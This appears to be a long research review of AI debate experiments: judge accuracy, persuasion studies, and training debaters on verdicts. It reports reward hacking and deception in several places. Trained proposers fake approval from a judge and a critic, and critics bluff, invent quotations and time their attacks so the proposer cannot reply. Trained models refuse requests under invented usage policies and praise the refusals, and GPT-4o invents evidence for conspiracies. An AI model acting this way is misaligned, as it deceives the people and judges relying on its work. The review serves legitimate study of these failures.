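The title of Khan and colleagues' paper is a general claim, but the main evidence comes from one unusual kind of task, in which the debaters have read a story and the judge hasn't. The story contains everything needed to decide the question, and the debaters can quote it. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and found the question unambiguous.

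A judge who cannot read the story learns something from almost any accurate quotation. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge could not find out.

They tested how much the quotations mattered by removing parts of the debate. Judges' accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and was much higher when they could only quote than when they did both. So the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side on balance. Similarly, in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the extracts had helped judges but the arguments hadn't. The stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, so they were persuasive at least partly because they were better at finding evidence,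 which is more useful to the side the story supports.

Verified quotations may not be necessary. Reedi and colleagues' instructions to debaters and judges don't mention them, and persuasiveness still rose with accuracy, but ten questions are too few to be sure.

Training may also explain some of the truth advantage. Khan and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to be honest, and noticed that these models often conceded when told to defend the wrong answer. A model that conceded less might defend wrong answers more successfully.

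### When the judge can see everything

If debate works mainly by giving the judge hidden information, it should help less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the debating.

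Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. On the tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the article worked better. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little as a judge, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse judging debates between copies of itself than answering alone.

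The link between persuasiveness and accuracy also weakened. All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage wasn't clearly larger for higher-rated debaters. Stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy somewhat when they had an article to quote, but hardly at all otherwise. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating but didn't significantly improve accuracy. This resembles the case above in which both sides gain 300 points and the judge is no more accurate.

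The results on open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, matter more for a verdict reward. That answer was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judges about equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, the judges caught wrong answers much more often but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Rewarding a consultant by the verdict would therefore reinforce many of the mistakes it already makes, and rewarding a debater that way would reinforce fewer.

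With newer models, debate has produced larger gains even when nothing is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, gave a solution and defended it. A second, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

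Judges' scores were measured in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Without a critic, judges mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and hearing the proposer defend its work made them more willing to agree with the proposer. For the three pairs that benefited, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many correct ones they rejected. Approving wrong solutions is the more important error to fix for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while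 withholding a reward only wastes a correct solution.

One judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, erred in the opposite direction, rejecting too many correct solutions when given only the solution. Adding the critic's opinion raised its acceptance rate for correct solutions by 33 percentage points.

Debate helped only the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge gpt-oss-20B summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Replacing one of the other judges with a stronger model reduced the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge could catch most errors without a critic.

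Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues didn't rate how persuasive their critics were, so their results are more direct evidence that a second opinion from a competent checker helps than that persuasive debaters do. Five pairs of models are also too few to show that the two conditions hold as a general rule.

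### One AI persuading one person

Studies of AI persuasion outside debate are less encouraging. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

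In the first experiment, participants initially rated their belief in the theory at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, which was also allowed to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant for either version, so on average arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage.

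The averages don't show that large shifts in the first experiment were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Of those people, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and said they learned more new information from them.

One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the model corrected the false claims in a second conversation.

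The overall result changed when Costello and colleagues added an instruction telling GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at 11.0. When it promoted a theory, the share of its checkable claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The advantage for truth in these conversations therefore depended heavily on how truthful the model's arguments were, and people's own ability to spot falsehoods hadn't been enough to produce it.

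AI systems can now clearly persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political. They had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

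Most of that advantage seems to come from the amount of text the AI wrote. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached using the AI that beat them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found that long, information-dense conversations shift political attitudes most.

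Costello and colleagues' results show that giving people more information can persuade them even when the information is false. AI judges can also be swayed by volume. Khan and colleagues found that theirs preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, so they capped the length of every argument. Without such a cap, rewarding debaters by the verdict would probably teach them to write more. Two AI debaters can produce text at the same speed, so neither has an advantage there, though either can still stall with distractions.

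The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how far one skilled persuader can shift the views of someone who hears no reply. They can't show whether people moved toward the truth, because policy proposals have no known correct answers to check against.

### Opponents, evidence and the judge's aim

The contrast with debate depends partly on the opponent. The best evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who used the same stories and quotation tool in both setups. More persuasive experts made the judge more accurate when they had an opponent and less accurate when they didn't. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' first experiment fit this pattern. After promoting a theory, the model rebutted its own false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 below where it had started. But participants also learned that the AI had misled them, which gave the correction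 an advantage that an honest debater doesn't get.

Besides an opponent, the judge needs a way to tell who is right. In a debate about a story, the judge can rely on verified quotations, and in a debate about code, they can work through an example by hand. People discussing chemicals in aircraft trails had no such way to check claims within the conversation. Instructing the persuader to be accurate partly made up for this by changing what it would claim, but that depends on the persuader obeying, whereas a quotation checker works without the debater's cooperation.

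The judges in debate experiments were also trying to find a correct answer. Parrish and colleagues' first judges earned 40 cents for each question they got right. Michael and colleagues ranked theirs by how much probability they gave the correct answer. These judges had little reason to prefer either side, because the stories were fictional and they hadn't read them. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In the persuasion studies, people reported their own opinions on subjects they had often encountered before. None of these experiments changed only the judge's aim, so it is hard to say how much the aim matters.

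Even judges who start near 50% have intuitions that a debater can use. In 29% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had played to a mistaken intuition. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges who held strong opinions beforehand, but later experiments that sort judges by their prior have. Their judges were also trying to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on ethical and political questions.

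## What do debaters learn when they are trained on the verdict?

Unlike picking the most convincing of 32 arguments, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them, so over many debates the model can learn ways of winning that it would almost never have tried at the start.

### From votes to a changed model

In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one model solves a mathematics problem as the *proposer* and responds to the solution as the *critic*. A weaker judge, which stays fixed throughout training, casts eight votes. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's is the remaining share.

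The training program has to work out which turn deserves credit for the verdict. It picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, has the model write several versions of that turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. It then updates the model using only those versions of the chosen turn.

A common next step is to compare each reward with the group's average, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) did in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Suppose four solutions to one problem get 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 of the votes. The average is 0.5, so training makes solutions like the first more likely and solutions like the last less likely. If all four got the same share, the model would learn nothing from the problem. One objection to rewarding debaters by a judge's honest verdict is based on this.

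If the solution with 0.75 of the votes is wrong and the one with 0.25 is right, the model learns to write more like the wrong one. Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm because they push the model in no particular direction over many problems, but systematic mistakes add up. If a judge tends to accept confident solutions, every confident solution gets a little more reward, and the model learns to write more confidently whether or not it is right. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*.

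### How judge hacking shows up

The typical sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a clear example without an opponent. A small language model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its work. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

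A simple sum shows where the extra approval came from:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Before training, 21% of the model's answers were right. The judge approved 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, or 72% overall. Training on the judge's verdict barely changed accuracy or approval of right answers, but it raised approval of wrong answers to about 91%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the known answers, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between approval and accuracy didn't grow. The gap therefore grew because of the judge's reward, not the training method.

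Kenton and colleagues track hacking with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is calculated from four counts: right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose a proposer solves 70 problems out of 100 both before and after some training, but becomes more convincing:

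| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Judge accuracy falls by only ten points, because the judge still does well on the many right answers, but MCC falls by more than half. MCC also falls if a critic misleads the judge into rejecting right answers.

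### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, half for training and half for testing. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The model they trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

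The judge saw only the proposer's solution in the baseline, and also saw a critique in the debate version. A third version rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, to estimate the best result training could reach.

| Proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| Match with the known answer | 77.3% |

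Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Two percentage points is a small difference, and the result comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues also say their statistics overstate the certainty, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more, because someone training on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so needs a method that is safe to run past that point. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while MCC and accuracy fell. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

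One baseline solution shows what the proposer had learned. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 comes next and that the secretary types it before the older letters. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may already be done or may arrive after some of the older letters have been typed. After its solution, the proposer made up approval from the judge and from a critic who wasn't part of that run, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws," and the real judge accepted the answer.

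This impersonation appeared in about 90% of the baseline's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained against a critic didn't develop these habits, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### The critic learns to bluff

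The critic earns votes only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is right. One version of the critic was nevertheless prompted to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A critic prompted to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way.

The reward could also override instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give wrong answers on purpose. The proposers obeyed at first, and one wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." With training they went back to solving the problems, and their peak accuracy was similar to that of ordinary proposers.

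The critics learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble over wording. In one debate, the proposer minimized an expression at a value its variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. In another, the solution was correct, but the critic made up an objection to how it handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

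This balance depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and all three kept training stable. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. But a limit may leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle error, so the judge may miss it. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

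The researchers keep only the proposer's opening answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies. They compare it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable as long as the judge can recognize most false objections. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, critics invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply helped a lot, bringing accuracy from training under the weak judge nearly to the level reached under the normal judge without a rebuttal.

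A side experiment suggests that critics don't bluff merely because they can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the known answers, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another for bringing the judge to the *correct* verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its first assessment too rarely.

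### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a more worrying result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the longest version, the proposer solved a competition problem, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and finally the critic responded again.

The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on true answers. But after the first 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first response and attack it in its last, when the proposer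 could no longer reply. A stronger judge's accuracy declined more slowly and by a smaller amount.

Each solution's reward is compared with the group's average, which helps explain why the proposer kept improving under a judge that rejected most of its correct work. If the critic's attacks cut the four shares in the earlier example to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the first solution is still above average and the last is still below. The proposer can learn from a judge that is far too harsh, provided the judge is a little less harsh on better solutions. If the critic wins every vote, all the shares are zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

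Wells and colleagues blame the debate's rules, under which the critic is always rewarded for a rejection, is never rewarded for honesty, and speaks last. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They also warn against giving the accuracy gains much weight, because the gains come from a single random seed and the debate prompts had been refined more than the baseline's.

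Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the difficulty of the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems Wells and colleagues used and correctly judge most solutions. They think this forced Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both the proposer and the critic had room to improve.

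That may be right, but the critics in the two studies behaved quite similarly. Both learned to bluster, and Kenton and colleagues' critics also took over when they could write at length. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues permitted. The length limit could therefore account for much of the difference, but neither group ran the comparison needed to find out.

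### Does the critic need training at all?

If critics learn to bluff, a designer might prefer to leave them untrained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested this without changing any model's weights. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then simulated increasing pressure on either side by selecting the solution or critique that did best with the judge from larger and larger samples.

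On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic countered this, and selecting the critic's most effective attacks made no further detectable difference. On visual puzzles, selecting by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so judges are easier to hack on some tasks than on others.

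Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which critics that didn't train alongside the proposer gave no better results than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used 28 questions and fairly light selection. A fixed critic may stop working once a proposer has trained against it for long enough, and only longer training runs can show whether it does.

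Better rules don't guarantee better training either. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained two small models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to stop debaters from relying on obscure arguments. The proofs for that protocol apply to debaters who already play well, but Guan and Hou's models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The models had only a billion parameters each and may have been too weak to play the game, so larger ones might do better.

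### An earlier success with assigned sides

In 2024, before these studies, Arnesen and colleagues showed that training debaters on verdicts could make a judge more accurate. They had Llama 3 8B debate copies of itself about short stories hidden from the judge, which earlier debate experiments had also used. The model produced two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in its side. After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the debaters' training did not use the correct answers.

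Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

Rebuttal added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% in double consultancy, which has no rebuttals. The gain seems to come mostly from having two sides and from the evidence they quote. This is consistent with the results for untrained debaters.

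Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so their experiment, unlike the 2026 studies, doesn't show which answers such training would lead debaters to choose.

### Without an answer key

All of these debate studies used known answers to check whether the winning answers were right. Moral questions usually can't be checked this way. Suppose training raises a judge's support for the proposer's answer about factory-farmed meat from 55% to 90%. The proposer may have found better arguments or a weakness in the judge. The reward rises equally in both cases, and nobody can calculate MCC, because all four of its counts depend on knowing which answers are right.

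Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping a more powerful AI judge out of training and using its verdicts in place of the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried something similar with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on general requests without checkable answers and without a debate opponent. When models were trained on simple judges, those judges' scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell, which exposed the hacking. But models trained on smaller judges that reasoned before scoring learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b as well. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. One of them beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by examining the outputs, since the scores looked excellent.

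Another test is whether the arguments also persuade a judge that wasn't used in training. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, win rates under the training judge and a second judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. A low correlation suggests that a debater has learned one judge's quirks, but a high one is weaker evidence that its arguments are sound, because judges can make the same mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of three models from different companies unanimously approved 55% of the trained model's wrong answers.

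Zhou largely solved that problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the answer it was judging. The judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. This works for grade-school mathematics because the judge can solve the problems. On a moral question, the judge's own answer is the view it held before the debate, so approving only answers that match it would train debaters to repeat that view.

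Wells and colleagues mention a more practical check: mix in some questions with known answers and see whether the judge gets worse on them. This could catch tricks that work on any subject. Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks carry over easily to new problems, perhaps because the judge's flaws stay much the same across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. For the same reason, a debater could learn a trick on mathematics and use it on ethics. But mathematics problems wouldn't reveal a debater that had learned to exploit the judge's moral sympathies.

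People can also read the debates, and they don't need an answer key to notice impersonation, invented quotations or a critic that writes in all capitals. Hacking is harder to spot in a calm argument that appeals to a moral intuition the judge holds strongly. The debater is exploiting an error if the intuition is mistaken and giving a good reason if it is sound, but the transcript would read the same either way.

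## Do debaters win by siding with what the judge already believes?

A debater that chooses its own side can try to win by defending whatever the judge already believes. This is easier than bluffing or impersonating the judge, which require the debater to find a weakness in the judge and learn to exploit it. How well siding with the judge works depends on how often arguments change the judge's mind and how much the debater knows about the judge.

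### Belief bias

Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, the argument "all roses need water, all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. But the reasoning is invalid, which is obvious when the same argument is made about cats.

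A judge whose prior is against a claim may reasonably want strong evidence for it. A judge with belief bias also gives that evidence less weight because it contradicts what they already believe, so the prior affects the verdict twice. In the earlier example, the judge starts at 4 to 1 against the truth, and the true side wins after three rounds because its arguments are twice as strong as its opponent's. If belief bias halved the weight the judge gave the true side's arguments, the two sides would cancel out and the judge would stay at 4 to 1 however long the debate lasted.

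Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018 under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For example, Bob might argue against a fishing method by assuming that fish feel pain, when the judge is sure they don't.

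They suggested five remedies:

1. Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
2. Give more weight to people who judge well. Earlier research had partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
3. Change the instructions or the setting. Asking people what they know instead of what they believe had raised scores on science tests, while studies of time pressure disagreed with each other.
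4. Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on debate for those.
5. Train the judges, or let them practise.

The second and fourth remedies need a way to recognise a good judgment, which is much easier on factual questions than on moral ones. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's bias. That would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and would do harm otherwise.

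One proposed test for moral questions is to choose a subject on which people answering alone are prone to bias, then measure how the bias changes as debates lengthen from one step to two or three. The main experiments on judges' prior beliefs have used factual questions instead, so that the researchers could tell whether a judge's change of mind was a correction or a mistake.

### People who start out wrong

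Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected 68 judges with strong opinions about COVID-19 from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges ruled on claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that talking can produce droplets small enough to hang in the air for eight to 14 minutes.

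Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, one for "true" and one for "false". The debaters could cite a collection of articles that included misinformation. The judges could question the debaters but couldn't open the articles.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 percentage points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance). But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

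The experiment is a weaker test of prior beliefs than the labels "mainstream" and "sceptic" suggest. Before any debate, mainstream judges were right about 64.2% of the claims and sceptics about 62.0%, so a judge's general views on COVID-19 did little to predict which claims they would get wrong. For example, neither group has an obvious reason to reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do.

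A judge's confidence in their first answer is a more direct measure of their prior. Debate corrected 61.5% of judges who started with a wrong answer and confidence of at most 40 out of 100, but only 33.3% of those who started wrong with confidence above 70. This doesn't prove belief bias, because an unbiased judge with a firm prior would also need more evidence to change their answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used topics on which people hold weaker opinions. Its 507 participants each judged one question about a development in science or technology, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges began with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. The debates were about more specific questions, such as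 whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them and then gave up.

Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

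Debate probably helps by less than 16 points. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be a return to normal after an unlucky start. Two more groups read debates before moving on to a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a related one correctly 58.4% of the time, which is too close to chance to show that what they learned from the first question helped with the second.

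The percentages for the 92 judges correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 34 | 4 |
| Wrong before | 19 | 35 |

Debate corrected 19 judges and misled only four, but a debater would still have won more often by defending the judge's first answer than by defending the correct one. Always defending the judge's first answer would have won 69 of the 92 debates (75%), compared with 53 (58%) for always defending the correct answer. The same calculation for Rahman and colleagues' debates gives 74% for the judge's first answer and 70% for the correct answer.

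A debater would have to know each judge's first answer to win this way, and the researchers kept these answers from the debaters. A debater who cannot tell one judge from another has to pick one answer for all of them. On average, the correct answer wins more often, in 58% of debates versus 42% for the false one. But the false answer still wins more often on a question where most judges start wrong and stay wrong. Judges with a mistaken general belief were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it, so most of them still chose the false answer.

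Telling people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. Hiding the judge's identity and opinions from the debaters makes sycophancy harder and takes little effort. This works less well in training, because debaters who face the same AI judge thousands of times can learn its opinions from the verdicts.

### Voting and discussion

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested the first of the 2018 remedies. After judges had answered individually, the study grouped judges of the same debate in threes and took each group's majority answer. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best result for any arrangement with human judges.

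A simple formula shows what voting can and cannot fix. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, then

chance that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges each independently have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, it is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore cancels errors that differ from judge to judge and magnifies errors that most judges share. In groups where most members started with a mistaken general belief, the majority was right 41.7% of the time after the debate. On a moral question where nearly everyone in a society starts from the same view, adding judges from that society would do little to correct that view if it is wrong.

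Discussion didn't make the human judges more accurate either. After a debate, groups of two to four people talked it over for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of AI judges gave a more troubling result. The researchers instructed each judge to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief, showed the panel a debate, and let the judges discuss it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the correct belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge alone in holding the mistaken belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, judges in the minority switched less often, but those with the correct belief still did so about twice as often as those with the mistaken one (16.5% and 8.6%).

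In panels of three that didn't have to agree, these correct minorities reported slightly more confidence than mistaken minorities did. Requiring a unanimous decision made the results worse. Panels in which two of the three judges held the correct belief were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% after it.

Mixing different models and giving them different demographic descriptions reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of minority judges who were wrong switched to the majority's view, compared with 11.1% of those who were right. The researchers changed the models and the descriptions together, so either could be responsible. They saw this switching only among AI judges.

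### AI judges with instructed beliefs

The same study tested single AI judges, with mixed results. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others didn't change significantly. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve.

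When the judge was instructed to hold a belief, debate often strengthened it. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before and after each procedure.

| | Told the correct general belief | Told a mistaken general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

The two changes under debate are small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.2 shifted the same way, and its accuracy when it started with a mistaken belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. This is plausibly because a debate always includes someone arguing for what the judge already believes, whereas a consultant arguing against that belief is unopposed, so the judge is more likely to defer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when it started with a mistaken belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the pattern doesn't hold for AI judges in general. The prompts also asked judges both to answer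 from their assigned perspective and to revise it for strong reasons, so judges may have kept their initial beliefs partly because they were following the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues had AI judges imitate their human participants, giving each judge a participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right in 77.3% of debates when the debaters knew nothing about them and in 78.5% when the debaters had read their judge's description. Telling the debaters about the judge did no visible harm here, but the debaters were assigned sides, so they could adapt their arguments to the judge but couldn't choose which answer to defend.

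AI judges given descriptions of people are also poor substitutes for those people. They reached the same verdict as their human counterpart in 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% for AI judges without a description and 50% for coin flips. Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges for another 184 claims about climate change, so their evidence about people comes only from debates about COVID-19.

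### Which side do debaters choose?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let debaters choose their side and gave them a description of the judge. The experiments with people had done neither. They also used questions without agreed answers, which makes this the closest experiment to rewarding debaters by the judge's verdict on moral questions.

They collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Another was whether a scientist should keep working on a project the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty of the questions were about matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

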